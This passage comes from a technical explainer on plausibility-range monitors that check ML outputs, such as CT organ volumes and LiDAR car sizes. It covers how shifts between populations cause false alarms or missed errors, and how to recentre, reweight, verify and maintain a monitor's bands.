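One known failure among 15 flags gives a precision of about 7%. If the check covered the 177 outlines in the table, the other 14 flags give a false-alarm rate of about 8%. Both figures are rough because nobody had drawn reference outlines for these scans, and Yamamoto inspected the images only for the organs furthest from their reference mass. Some of the less extreme flags may have been real failures, which would make the precision higher. The check may also have missed faulty outlines with ordinary masses, so its sensitivity is unknown. Even if the count is right, 15 flags are so few that the data are statistically compatible with a precision anywhere from 0.2% to 32%.

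The article calls the band wide but does not give its limits, so readers cannot calculate how many flags to expect. The spleen allows a rough comparison because its ICRP reference mass is 150 g, the same as the median of the invented organ in earlier sections. If healthy spleens also had that organ's log standard deviation of 0.35, their 95% band would be 76 to 298 g. The median spleen in the cancer collections, at 1.72 times the reference mass, would then be ln(1.72)/0.35 = 1.55 standard deviations above the reference median. With an unchanged spread, the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 34%, or about 13 of the 38 spleens. The actual check raised only 15 mass flags across all organs, so its band was probably wider than this.

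### Healthy people differ too

Yamamoto used the ICRP values for adult men for every patient. *Accuracy of patient-specific CT organ doses from Monte Carlo simulations* (Verfaillie, Rutten and colleagues, 2024) lists the reference liver mass as 1,800 g for men and 1,400 g for women. With an assumed standard deviation of 300 g, a 95% band around the male value would flag 27% of correctly outlined livers in healthy women.

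This also makes the liver's ratio of 1.06 harder to interpret. If half the patients were women, healthy livers would average about 0.89 times the male reference. The ratio could therefore be close to 1 because livers enlarged by disease offset the lighter livers of women.

In other populations the mismatch is in the opposite direction. *Nationwide organ volume distributions and cross-sectional age-associated differences in abdominal CT* (Kikuchi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports TotalSegmentator measurements from 49,764 routine scans at nine Japanese university hospitals. The median liver volume was 1,195 ml in men and 1,024 ml in women, while the ICRP masses correspond to 1,700 and 1,320 ml. More than 90% of the men had a liver smaller than the male reference. The assumed band of 912 to 2,088 ml would be a poor choice in these hospitals because, judging from the published percentiles,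 about 12% of the men's livers and 30% of the women's are below its lower edge.

Replacing healthy volunteers with hospital patients does not solve the problem by itself, because hospitals differ. In *Building Large-Scale Quantitative Imaging Databases with Multi-Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Winkel, Breit and colleagues (2021) measured organs in 431 patients whom a Swiss hospital had scanned for suspected intestinal bleeding. The middle half of their spleen volumes ranged from about 160 to 400 ml, compared with 84 to 168 ml among the Japanese men, so a typical spleen in the Swiss group would be large in the Japanese group. Some of the Swiss patients had diseases that enlarge the spleen, though the two studies also used different segmentation programs, which may explain part of the gap.

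A change of population can invalidate even a hard limit, such as a rule that every complete abdominal scan must show two kidneys. Counts published by Kikuchi and colleagues imply that TotalSegmentator outlined exactly one kidney in 3.3% of patients. Some of these patients will have lost a kidney to surgery, and in others the program will have missed one.

### What reviewers find at the extremes

Winkel and colleagues checked some of their extreme values. For each organ, they picked one case at random from the lowest tenth of volumes and one from the highest tenth, and a radiology resident outlined the organ by hand.

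| Organ | Low case | Automatic / manual volume | High case | Automatic / manual volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Lung volume reduction | 930 / 892 ml | Obstructive lung disease | 4,773 / 4,629 ml |
| Liver | Part of liver removed | 791 / 743 ml | Acute viral hepatitis | 4,562 / 4,392 ml |
| Spleen | No disease | 66 / 60 ml | Blood-cell disease | 2,608 / 2,589 ml |
| Kidneys | Kidney removed | 0 / 0 ml | Kidney infection | 269 / 256 ml |

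All eight extreme volumes were real. Seven had a medical explanation, and the eighth was a small, healthy spleen. But eight cases are too few to show that errors are rare. If 30% of the extreme volumes had been errors, a random sample of eight would still contain no errors about 6% of the time.

The automatic volume was 1 to 10% larger than the manual one in all seven cases where there was an organ to measure, a pattern that a check for gross errors would miss. If errors in both directions were equally likely, all seven would fall in the same direction only one time in 64. Either the program draws its outlines slightly too large or the resident drew them slightly too small.

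In other data, extreme values come from both disease and error. *miniMORPH* (2026), a program for measuring infant brains on low-field MRI, flagged any scan with a region more than two standard deviations from the average for its age group and cohort. Reviewers found that some flags came from movement during the scan, faults in image reconstruction, or images that cut off the bottom of the cerebellum. Others came from unusually large ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, which the program had often outlined correctly. The reviewers excluded scans only for a clear segmentation failure or severe artefact, and kept those with real biological variation.

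Vasilev, Pamova and colleagues (2025), in *Outliers and anomalies in training and testing datasets for AI-powered morphometry*, classified outliers in spleen measurements by cause. Three radiologists had measured spleen length and thickness in 197 patients from Moscow hospitals. The researchers used several statistical and machine-learning methods to find outliers, which an expert then reviewed. Of 32 outliers, 4 were typing errors, 15 were measuring errors and 13 were abnormal organs. The precision for errors was therefore 59%, far above the 7% in Yamamoto's study.

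The two precisions are not directly comparable, since Vasilev and colleagues searched for human mistakes and pooled many methods. They also identified outliers by comparing patients within one dataset, so they had no separate reference population that could differ from the patients. Still, the difference is in the direction the formula predicts. When the reference values suit the patients, fewer healthy or diseased organs fall outside the band, and errors make up a larger share of the flags.

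The results also depended on the method. A nearest-neighbour search found all four typing errors, three measuring errors and only one abnormal organ. An autoencoder found nine measuring errors but also eight abnormal organs.

### Disease that causes the failure

In the examples so far, disease has produced unusual values that the network measured correctly. Disease can also make the network draw a wrong outline whose volume may still be ordinary.

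*Artificial intelligence based automatic quantification of epicardial adipose tissue* (2021) describes a network that outlines the fat around the heart. A visual review of 1,400 scans found eight unsatisfactory outlines. Four of those patients had major anatomical variations: a large hernia beside the heart, breast implants, a surgically reconstructed oesophagus and a partly paralysed diaphragm. The eight outlines gave volumes of 50 to 172 ml, all within 1.7 standard deviations of the value expected for the patient's weight and waist. A 95% band, even one adjusted for body size, would have flagged none of them.

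Polycystic kidney disease, which fills the kidneys with cysts and can enlarge them greatly, could make a volume check accept wrong outlines and flag correct ones. According to *Assessment of autosomal dominant polycystic kidney disease severity* (2026), TotalSegmentator's median Dice score for such kidneys was only 0.45, although its training data had included some kidneys with cysts. Suppose a diseased kidney has a volume of 700 ml and the network outlines only part of it and no other tissue. A Dice score of 0.45 then corresponds to an outline of about 203 ml. The band assumed earlier for a healthy kidney, based on a mean of 160 ml and a standard deviation of 30 ml, runs from 101 to 219 ml, so it would accept the failed outline and flag a correct one of 700 ml.

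Disease does not always make a network worse, and small samples can exaggerate the effect. Vasilev and colleagues report that an open-source spleen model failed on their 13 abnormal organs. Its length measurement fell within the range of the three radiologists' values in 3 of the 13 cases (23%), but the figure for all patients was 22%, so the model was no worse on abnormal organs by this measure. Its thickness measurement fell within the range in 1 of the 13 (8%), compared with 18% overall, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

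### German and American cars

Vehicles provide a cleaner example, because large datasets with human-drawn boxes exist for several countries. *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (Wang, Chen et al., 2020) compares five of them. Cars in KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe in Germany, have a mean length of 3.89 metres. Cars in the dataset that the self-driving company Waymo recorded in Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco have a mean length of 4.80 metres. The difference is partly due to what people buy. At the time, the best-selling vehicle in the United States was a pickup truck about 5 metres long, while in Germany it was a compact car of about 4 metres.

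Wang and colleagues give the means but not the standard deviations, so the table uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.43 metres for all five datasets. With that value, a 99% band from KITTI runs from 2.78 to 5.00 metres, and the table applies this band to every dataset. The Waymo mean is 2.1 standard deviations above the KITTI mean, so the formula gives a false-alarm rate of 32% for Waymo.

| Dataset | Where recorded | Mean car length | Correct lengths outside the KITTI band |
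|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe | 3.89 m | 1% |
| Argoverse | Miami, Pittsburgh | 4.51 m | 13% |
| nuScenes | Boston, Singapore | 4.64 m | 20% |
| Lyft | Palo Alto | 4.73 m | 27% |
| Waymo | Phoenix, Mountain View, San Francisco | 4.80 m | 32% |

For Waymo, the share of correct cars flagged depends heavily on the assumed spread. It would be 51% with a standard deviation of 0.35 metres and 22% with 0.50 metres, although the band is meant to flag only 1%.

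A mismatch in one class is weak evidence of a mismatch in another. Wang and colleagues found that pedestrian sizes differed less between the datasets than car sizes did, so a pedestrian band from Germany might work well enough in the United States while the car band did not.

### Detectors that carry their training sizes abroad

The same study shows that detectors learn the car sizes of the place where they were trained. Wang and colleagues trained two LiDAR-based detectors on each dataset and tested them on the others. They counted a detection as correct if its overlap with the true box (the volume the two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together) was more than 0.7. Average precision, which rewards finding the cars and penalises false detections, fell sharply when the detectors were tested on data from another country.

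| PointRCNN detector, cars within 30 m | Average precision | With the true box sizes inserted | Detector trained on local data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on Waymo, tested on KITTI | 13.1 | 78.2 | 82.5 |
| Trained on KITTI, tested on Waymo | 11.9 | 77.1 | 85.3 |

For the middle column, Wang and colleagues replaced the size of each detected box with the size of the true box and left its position and direction unchanged. This removed most of the loss, so the detectors had found the cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size. A LiDAR sensor measures only the surfaces of a car that face it, so the detector has to estimate the car's full size from the cars in its training data.

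The difference in average dimensions is enough to explain many of the failures. A box with Waymo's mean length, width and height, centred on a car with KITTI's mean dimensions, has an overlap of only 0.53. In practice, the predicted sizes moved slightly towards the local ones because the sensor measures part of each car.

This causes a plausibility-range monitor to miss errors, the opposite of the false alarms on American cars. Suppose a company uses its Waymo-trained detector in Germany with a band set from the Waymo data. Assume for simplicity that the detector reports the same distribution of car lengths as in its training data, with a mean of 4.80 metres and a standard deviation of 0.43 metres. The 99% Waymo band, from 3.69 to 5.91 metres, accepts 99% of these lengths, although they are on average 0.91 metres too long.

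The next table shows how often each band would flag this detector in Germany, and how often it would flag a detector that measures German cars correctly.

| Band | Waymo-trained detector, cars too long | Correct detector |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 3.69–5.91 m | 1% flagged | 32% flagged |
| German, 2.78–5.00 m | 32% flagged | 1% flagged |

With the Waymo band, the company would see very few flags and might conclude that the detector works well in Germany. If its engineers then retrained the detector on German cars, the flag rate would rise to 32%, making the improvement look like a fault.

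The German band is the right one, but it flags only about a third of the wrong lengths, because 4.8 metres is a plausible length for a German car even when the car being measured is really 3.9 metres long. If the detector adapted partly and reported an average of 4.5 metres, the German band would flag only 12% of its output.

A batch check works far better here because the error affects every car. The mean length of 100 distinct cars has a standard error of 0.043 metres, so an error of 0.91 metres is 21 standard errors. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per batch, the check would have a more than 90% probability of detecting this error from only four distinct cars. The partly adapted detector's smaller error would still be 14 standard errors in a batch of 100.

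However, the batch check needs the German mean. Compared with the Waymo mean, the biased detector's average of 4.80 metres would look perfect.

### Three causes of the same symptom

The formula gave 32% for correctly measured American cars and for wrongly measured German ones. It is a false-alarm rate for the American cars and a sensitivity for the German ones, and the flags alone do not show which applies. For averages, the difference has three parts:

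average output − reference mean = difference in cases + difference in label conventions + bias of the system.

Extra flags may occur because the monitored cars or organs differ from those in the reference population, as the enlarged spleens in the cancer collections did. In that case, the outputs are correct and the extra flags are false alarms.

**Different label conventions.** Annotators may classify or measure identical objects differently. Waymo's labels count all kinds of vehicles as cars, while KITTI has a separate class for trucks. Argoverse labels Ford F-Series pickups as cars, but nuScenes labels some of them as trucks.

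A difference between the monitored cases and the reference population can affect the spread much more than the mean. Suppose, with assumed numbers, that 97% of the vehicles in a class called "car" are ordinary cars with a mean length of 4.67 metres and a standard deviation of 0.43 metres. The other 3% are lorries and buses with a mean of 9 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres. The large vehicles raise the overall mean by only 0.13 metres, but they more than double the standard deviation, to 0.92 metres. A band of 2.58 standard deviations around the mean then runs from 2.4 to 7.2 metres. It would accept an ordinary car of average length even if the detector overestimated its length by 2.4 metres.

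How annotators draw the boxes also matters. Wang and colleagues collected the dimensions of cars sold in Germany and the United States over four years. The American cars were 0.75 metres longer than the German ones, close to the 0.78 metre difference between KITTI and the average of the other datasets. But they were only 0.14 metres wider, while the datasets differ by 0.37 metres. The sales figures cover different places and later years than KITTI, which dates from 2011. Since the lengths agree, though, some of the extra width may come from how annotators drew the boxes, for example whether they included the mirrors. A width band based on sales data could then flag correct boxes even if it described the local cars accurately.

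What counts as a failure also depends on the dataset's labelling conventions. A Waymo-trained detector that labels a lorry as a car is correct under Waymo's definition but wrong under KITTI's.

**A biased system** measures wrongly even when the cases and conventions match those of the reference population. The formula still applies, with the bias as *d*, and gives the share of wrong outputs that the monitor flags. Suppose a segmentation model draws every spleen 2 millimetres too large all round. For a roughly spherical spleen of 150 ml, this adds about 19% to the volume. With the log standard deviation of 0.35, that is a shift of half a standard deviation, so a 95% band flags only 7.9% of the outlines, compared with 5% when there is no bias. Yamamoto notes that the checks in the CT study likewise could not detect a boundary that was a few millimetres out everywhere.

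The three parts can cancel. When the Waymo-trained detector runs in Germany and the monitor uses Waymo's reference values, the cars and labels together contribute −0.91 metres and the bias contributes +0.91 metres. The sum is zero, so neither a band nor a batch mean shows anything unusual.

To separate differences in the cases from bias in the system, developers need measurements that do not come from the monitored system. People can label a sample of cases from the operating population, using the same conventions as the reference data. The difference between the mean of these labels and the reference mean shows how far the cases differ. The difference between the system's outputs and the labels for the same objects shows the system's bias, plus any difference in convention that it learned from its training data. This second comparison needs relatively few objects because each object serves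 as its own control. If annotators label some objects under both the reference and training conventions, developers can estimate the effect of convention separately.

Without such labels, the cause often remains uncertain. In Yamamoto's study, inspecting the images showed that the largest spleens were real, but the pancreas mass, 39% below its reference value, remains unexplained. The network is less accurate on the pancreas than on the other four organs, with a published Dice score of 0.887, but a low Dice score doesn't show whether the outlines are too small or too large. The patients' anatomy or the contrast agent used in some scans could also be responsible.

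In the Japanese data, the median pancreas in men was 64 ml, which at a density close to that of water is a little under half the ICRP reference mass. The men's livers were about 70% of the reference, so the pancreas was small relative to the liver, as it was in the other study. The patients came from different countries, but both studies used versions of TotalSegmentator and both comparisons use the ICRP values. This makes a difference in cases less likely to be the whole explanation and suggests either a bias in the network or a difference between the reference mass and what an outline on a CT scan includes. Age may still contribute, since half of the Japanese men were over 70 and Kikuchi and colleagues found smaller pancreases at older ages. Outlines drawn by hand on the same scans would show whether the network is biased.

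## Refitting the band to a new population and keeping it current

Medical laboratories often adopt a reference interval from a manufacturer or another laboratory, and they can check with a small sample whether it suits their own patients. In its implementation guide, the standards institute CLSI tells them to measure about 20 reference people from the local population and keep the interval if no more than two values fall outside it. The original interval must come from at least 120 people, and the two populations should be similar in location and demographics.

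Developers of a plausibility-range monitor can do the same with 20 local cases that people have measured independently of the monitored system. If a share *q* of correct local cases lies outside the band, the probability that the band passes is

(1 − *q*)²⁰ + 20*q*(1 − *q*)¹⁹ + 190*q*²(1 − *q*)¹⁸.

The table compares this rule with a stricter one that uses 100 cases and allows eight outside.

| Correct local cases outside the band | Passes with 20 cases | Passes with 100 cases |
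|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 94% |
| 10% | 68% | 32% |
| 20% | 21% | 0.1% |
| 32% | 2% | Almost never |

Twenty cases are enough to expose a gross mismatch, such as the German car band that excluded 32% of American cars. But a band that raises twice the intended number of false alarms passes two times in three. Under the full guideline, a laboratory can test 20 new people if three or four of the first 20 values fall outside the band. This second attempt raises the pass rate to 99% for a sound band, but it also raises it to 29% for a band that excludes 20% of cases. Without it, a hospital that checks twelve sound organ bands should expect about one to fail.

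The rule also cannot detect a band that is too wide, because such a band excludes almost nobody. *A Novel Tool for the Rapid and Transparent Verification of Reference Intervals* (2024) found this problem with several blood tests, including creatinine in both sexes. It also found that the rule can wrongly reject an interval if the supposedly healthy sample includes people who are slightly ill.

Developers can learn more from the same 20 measurements by comparing their mean with the reference mean. If local livers average 1,800 ml instead of the assumed 1,500, the 95% band excludes 17% of them and still passes the count 31% of the time. The mean of 20 volumes has a standard error of 67 ml, so a test of the mean at the 5% level would detect the difference more than 99% of the time. Comparing the standard deviations would detect a band set for twice the local standard deviation just as reliably.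 Both tests assume normally distributed volumes and a large reference population.

### Recentring and adjusting

If the band fails, the easiest remedy needs no local measurements. The developers find outside statistics for both places, such as vehicle registrations or sales, and move both edges of the band by the difference between the averages. For organ masses and other quantities that vary by a percentage, they multiply both edges by the ratio of the averages instead.

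In the sales figures mentioned earlier, American cars are 0.75 metres longer than German ones. Shifting the German band of 2.78 to 5.00 metres up by that amount gives 3.53 to 5.75 metres. With the same assumed standard deviation, the share of correct Waymo cars outside the band drops from 32% to about 1.5%, close to the intended 1%.

Recentring works less well for width. The sales figures differ by only 0.14 metres, but the labelled boxes differ by 0.37. If widths have a standard deviation of 0.10 metres, a recentred 99% band would still flag about 39% of correct boxes. Sales data cannot correct for differences in how annotators draw boxes, and an average does not show whether the spread has changed.

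A covariate-adjusted band requires additional data about each case, such as the patient's age, sex or height. Suppose liver volume rises by 20 ml per centimetre of height, with a residual standard deviation of 240 ml, and patients at a new hospital are 12 centimetres shorter on average, so their livers are 240 ml smaller on average. The unadjusted band then flags 12.6% of correct outlines, while a band around the volume expected for each patient's height still flags 5%. But if mean liver volume differs between the populations by only 10 ml per centimetre of difference in mean height, the adjustment is too large and the adjusted band flags 7.9%.

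### Reweighting the reference cases

Developers can also keep the old reference cases and count some of them more heavily. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction in this way. For a split conformal threshold with a target false-alarm rate *α*, the steps are:

1. Give each reference case a weight equal to the share of its group in the operating population divided by the group's share in the reference population.
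2. Calculate how unusual each reference case is and sort the scores.
3. Add the new case with its own weight and an infinite score, as a margin for the value not yet seen.
4. Divide every weight by the total.
5. Set the threshold at the smallest score for which the weights up to and including that score add up to at least 1 − *α*.

Suppose 1,000 reference outlines come from 800 patients under 65 and 200 older ones, while 60% of the new hospital's patients are older. Suppose also that the score is the distance from the expected volume, and that it varies more among older patients. Each younger case then gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older case gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3.

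| Threshold | Younger cases above | Older cases above | Share of reference cases above | Weighted share above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 22 | 28 | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| 2.4 | 13 | 22 | 3.5% | 7.3% |
| 2.65 | 6 | 15 | 2.1% | 4.8% |

The old threshold of about 2.2 would flag 9.5% of correct outlines at the new hospital. For a 5% target, the weighted threshold is about 2.65. It is one or two places higher in the ranked scores for an older patient, because that patient's own weight is 3 instead of 0.5.

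The 5% is an average over all patients. At a threshold of 2.65, the monitor flags 0.75% of correct outlines for younger patients and 7.5% for older ones. If the monitor receives each patient's age, separate thresholds can give both groups a rate of 5%, whatever their shares of the population. Reweighting is more useful when the developers know only those shares. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that will not release a sensitive patient characteristic but can disclose what fraction of its patients have it.

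### What the weights cost

Unequal weights make the threshold depend on fewer cases. A common formula for the *effective sample size* is

(Σ *w*ᵢ)² / Σ *w*ᵢ²,

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of case *i*. For the two age groups it gives 1,000²/2,000, or 500 cases.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They aimed for 90% coverage and chose test cases whose characteristics differed from those of the reference cases. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 82.2% of the true values, and weighted ones covered 90.8%. Coverage of the weighted intervals varied more across random splits, about as much as that of ordinary intervals built from a sample of the same effective size.

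The formula can be too optimistic if the heavily weighted cases also have the highest scores. In the age example, most scores near the threshold belong to older patients, so the false-alarm rate varies as much as it would with about 360 unweighted cases, not 500. Pournaderi (2026) derives a more cautious figure in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. It is the number of reference cases divided by the average weight in the most heavily weighted fraction of the operating population, where that fraction equals the false-alarm target. For the two age groups that average is 3, so the figure is 333 cases.

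In Pournaderi's example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the reference data and 1% of the operating population, so each member has a weight of about 21. Dividing by the largest weight would reduce 1,000 reference cases to 48. Dividing instead by Pournaderi's average, which is 5.2 for a 5% target, would leave 192. But a random sample of 1,000 would include nobody from the subgroup 61% of the time, leaving no case to apply the weight to.

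When there are too many covariates to read the weights off a table of shares, the developers can train a classifier to distinguish reference cases from operating cases. They then weight each case by *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the estimated probability that the case comes from the operating population. In the wing experiment, two such classifiers each gave 91.0% coverage. One of them, a random forest, sometimes returned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

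Researchers have since applied such weights to medical segmentation, although their intervals are for the true size of one structure in one image, not for a population. In *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026) calculated separate weighted limits below and above the estimated volume of each part of a brain tumour. A monitor can also set each edge of its band from a separate weighted percentile. The tumour intervals were 8 to 14% narrower than symmetric ones, and their observed coverage was statistically compatible with the 90% target for every class. This is weak evidence that they meet the target, because with 73 test scans an observed coverage of 82% would also have been compatible.

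### Where reweighting fails

Every kind of case in the operating population must also occur in the reference population. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates this condition for weighted conformal prediction. If the reference pedestrians come from business districts and include no children, the weight for children requires division by zero. A classifier that separates the two populations almost perfectly is a sign that they barely overlap.

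The method also assumes that the distribution of values within each group stays the same. Suppose the older patients at the new hospital are also sicker, so their volumes average one unit higher on the score's scale. The weighted threshold of 2.65 then flags about 9% of all correct outlines, nearly as many as the old threshold was expected to flag. Weighting by age cannot correct this, and age records alone would not reveal it, so developers need some independently measured local cases from each large group to check the assumption.

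Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan (2025) show in *COMPASS* that whether reweighting restores coverage depends on the choice of weights. They changed the mix of easy and difficult cases in images of bowel tissue and skin lesions, then set intervals for the segmented area. Unweighted intervals covered too few true areas in the tissue images. Weights based on class labels did not restore coverage for the skin lesions, even though the shift was a change in class proportions. Only their method, with weights based on the network's deep features, met the target on both datasets. They warn that the estimated weights may be inaccurate when the shift is large.

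In a plausibility-range monitor, weights based on the monitored network's own features will also be wrong if the network represents an unfamiliar case as a familiar one. Weights based on age, sex, scanner type or vehicle registrations avoid this problem because these variables do not depend on the network.

### When class shares change

A different correction applies under *label shift*, where the classes' shares change but each class looks the same as before. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) weights each reference case by its class's new share divided by its old one. In the paper's simulation, three classes changed from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, so the weights were 3, 0.33 and 1.67. The weighted conformal sets reached their target coverage, while ordinary ones fell short. *Conformal Prediction for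 Molecular Properties under Label Shift* (2026) reports the same pattern for continuous values.

Only a band shared by several classes needs these weights to control false alarms. If each class has its own band, the car band flags the same share of correctly detected cars however many cars there are, as long as those cars have the same distribution of lengths as before.

The new shares still affect the precision of flags, and the detector's labels give a distorted estimate of them. Suppose a detector labels 90% of pedestrians as pedestrians, but also 20% of cyclists. If 48% of its labels in a new city are "pedestrian", the true share *x* satisfies

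0.9*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.48,

so *x* is 40%. Only three-quarters of the objects labelled as pedestrians really are pedestrians. If the true share fell to 10%, only a third would be. The failure rate for that label would then be much higher, and the cost rule would call for a narrower band.

This calculation assumes that the detector confuses the classes as often as it did in the labelled data. If the new city also has worse lighting, the estimated shares will be wrong.

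### Collecting local cases

A fresh local reference sample makes the fewest assumptions, but people have to measure every case in it. For some populations, there is little alternative. *Establishment and verification of reference intervals for blood cell analysis in extremely high altitude* gives a haemoglobin interval of 161 to 243 g/l for healthy men in the Ali region of Tibet. The upper limit for men at sea level is usually around 175 g/l, so a sea-level interval would flag many healthy men in Ali.

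The study then checked its new intervals on 20 samples, and every interval passed. The rule counts how many values fall outside an interval but ignores how far outside they are. The interval for one measure of variation in red-cell size was 37.9 to 53.4, and it passed even though the reported range for the 20 samples was 35.5 to 67.2.

A full local sample needs at least 120 cases per partition, but if only the mean has changed, the developers can adjust the band using the 20 cases from a failed check. They centre the band on the mean of those 20 cases and keep the spread from the large reference population. For a 95% band, the resulting false-alarm rate averages 5.6%, however far the mean has shifted. Estimating a new spread takes many more cases.

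### When a refit hides the system's errors

A band refitted to the monitored system's own outputs will share any bias in them. These outputs are a tempting source because the system produces new measurements every day. For example, if a company in Germany refitted its car-length band to the outputs of the Waymo-trained detector described earlier, the band would accept the overlong boxes and the flag rate would look perfect.

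Repeated refits can also hide a slow decline. Suppose changes to a hospital's scanner settings make a segmentation model's liver outlines 1% smaller each month, and the hospital refits the band monthly to the latest outputs. After two years the outlines are 21% too small, but the monitor has flagged about 5% of them every month. By then, the original band would flag 13%.

Refitting can hide a sudden rise in failures in the same way. Collapsed masks among the past outputs pull the band's lower edge down, as in the earlier contamination example. After a refit, the monitor would therefore catch fewer partly collapsed outlines just as they become more common.

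Refitting only to outputs that passed the monitor narrows the band each time, because each refit cuts the tails off a sample that has already lost its tails. If the developers set the band to the central 95% of accepted outputs each time, the share of correct outputs flagged rises from 5% to 9.75% after one refit and 43% after ten.

Direct published evidence on self-confirming refits is scarce. The closest comes from *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (2026), which estimates weights from pseudo-labels, which a model supplies in place of people. Coverage fell as the shift grew, and the paper attributes this partly to errors in those labels. The mechanism follows from the arithmetic, so it does not depend on that experiment.

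Several rules reduce the risk:

- **Refit to independent measurements.** Hand-drawn outlines or readings from another sensor can show that the outputs are biased. Asking reviewers to approve the system's outlines is weaker, because they may accept an edge that is a few millimetres out everywhere.
- **Freeze the hard limits.** No refit should make an empty liver outline acceptable on a complete abdominal scan, however many such outlines the system produces.
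- **Limit each change and the total change.** In the two-year example, each refit moves the centre by at most 15 ml, or 0.05 standard deviations, so a limit on single changes would not stop it. Developers also need a limit on the distance from the last independently measured band, such as half a standard deviation. Beyond that, they measure new cases.
- **Keep the previous band running.** If the new band flags far fewer outputs than the old one, someone should inspect the outputs on which they disagree before the new band takes over.

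### Watching the flag rate

With 5,000 outputs a month and an expected flag rate of 5%, the observed rate should fall between about 4.2% and 5.8% in 99% of months if it varies only by chance. A rate above or below those limits deserves investigation. A low rate matters because a detector that increasingly reports typical sizes regardless of the object will produce fewer flags while becoming less accurate.

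Counting flags at each edge separately makes a shift in the mean easier to detect. If the mean rises by a quarter of a standard deviation, flags at the upper edge increase from 2.5% to 4.4% of outputs, while those at the lower edge fall from 2.5% to 1.4%. The total rises only from 5% to 5.7%. With 1,000 outputs, that rise is about one standard error and easy to miss, but the difference between the upper and lower counts is more than four standard errors.

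Because the flag rate alone cannot separate a changed population from a system that has become worse, developers need further tests.

| Test | If the population changed | If the system became worse |
|---|---|---|
| Run stored scans through the current system | Same outputs as before | Different outputs, if the software changed |
| Measure recent cases by hand | Measurements differ from the reference values but agree with the outputs | Measurements match the reference values but differ from the outputs |
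| Compare ages, diagnoses or vehicle types with earlier months | Often changed | Usually unchanged |
| Compare dates and sites | Change follows the patients or routes | Change often begins with an update or at one scanner |

Hand measurement is the most informative of these tests. A network whose software has not changed can still do worse on images from a new scanner, and stored scans would not reveal that. Hand measurement also needs far fewer cases than the batch check described earlier, which needed about 660. If the difference between outputs and hand measurements has a standard deviation of 60 ml, 27 livers are enough to detect a 45 ml bias with 90% probability and a 1% false-alarm rate. If both causes are present, the developers should repair the system before they refit the band.

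Developers should check the band at fixed intervals, and also whenever they install a new model version, change a scanner or sensor, adopt new labelling rules, start at a new site, or find that the flag rate is staying outside its limits. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) recommends recalibrating monitors at set intervals as part of regular maintenance, and continuously logging each monitor's decisions so that engineers can later study the failures it missed.

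For each band, the record should include:

- the edges, the target false-alarm rate and the method of calculation
- who or what was in the reference population, where and when, and who measured them
- any weights, with the effective sample size
- the version of the monitored system and the dates on which the band was in use
- the result of the latest local check, and who approved the change

The record should also include old bands. Without them, nobody can tell whether an output from last year passed because it was ordinary or because the band was wider then.

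### Subgroup bands when people dispute the groups

Separate bands can equalise false-alarm rates between groups, but people may disagree about whether a grouping is legitimate or describes the real cause of a difference. Neutrophils, for example, are white blood cells that fight infection, and doctors often treat a count below 1.5 billion per litre as low. Many healthy people of African or Middle Eastern ancestry have counts below that limit because of a genetic variant called Duffy-null, and their lower counts do not appear to make them more prone to infection.

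A calculation with assumed numbers shows who is worse off under each choice. Suppose healthy counts are log-normal with a log standard deviation of 0.4 and a median of 2.5 in people with the variant and 3.6 in everyone else. The last two columns show how often each limit flags people whose counts a drug has reduced by 60%.

| Lower limit | Healthy, Duffy-null | Healthy, others | After the drug, Duffy-null | After the drug, others |
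|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 for everyone | 10% | 1.4% | 84% | 54% |
| 1.1 for everyone | 2% | 0.2% | 59% | 25% |
| 1.1 for Duffy-null, 1.5 for others | 2% | 1.4% | 59% | 54% |

With a common limit of 1.5, healthy people with the variant have seven times as many false alarms as everyone else. A false alarm can lead to repeated tests, a bone-marrow biopsy, delayed chemotherapy or exclusion from a drug trial. Lowering the limit for everyone removes most of these false alarms without asking anyone about their ancestry, but more than half the drug reactions previously caught in people without the variant then go unnoticed.

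Many hospitals already record race, but it is an imprecise guide to the Duffy-null variant. If the limit were based on race, Black patients without the variant would get the lower limit, and the monitor would flag only 25% of their drug reactions instead of 54%. Duffy-null patients recorded as belonging to another group would keep the high false-alarm rate. A limit based on a blood test for Duffy status avoids both errors, but it requires an extra test and a decision about patients who have not had it. Where earlier results exist, comparing a patient's count with their own usual count may make grouping unnecessary.

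Developers of an organ-volume monitor face a similar choice if volumes differ between ethnic groups. Adjusting the band for height and weight may account for much of the difference without using ethnicity. If a difference remains, a common band will send more correct outlines from one group for review and may delay those patients' results. Separate bands can prevent this, but they may also hide the model's lower accuracy in one group, especially if the bands are set from the model's own outputs. Hand-measured cases from each group can show whether the organ volumes really differ or the model is less accurate for one group, and developers need these cases even if they choose a common band.

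## Testing the monitor before relying on it

To measure a monitor's sensitivity, developers need examples of failures. These can be real mistakes by the monitored system, faults inserted into correct outputs, or mistakes the system makes on deliberately degraded images. Developers can also run the monitor alongside the system and log its flags without acting on them.

### Labelled failures from the operating population

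The most informative test uses mistakes the system made on inputs from actual use. Reviewers label a random sample of outputs as correct or failed, and the developers count how many of the failures the monitor flagged. This takes a lot of labeling because failures are usually rare. If 1% of outputs fail, reviewers have to check about 3,000 to find 30 failures.

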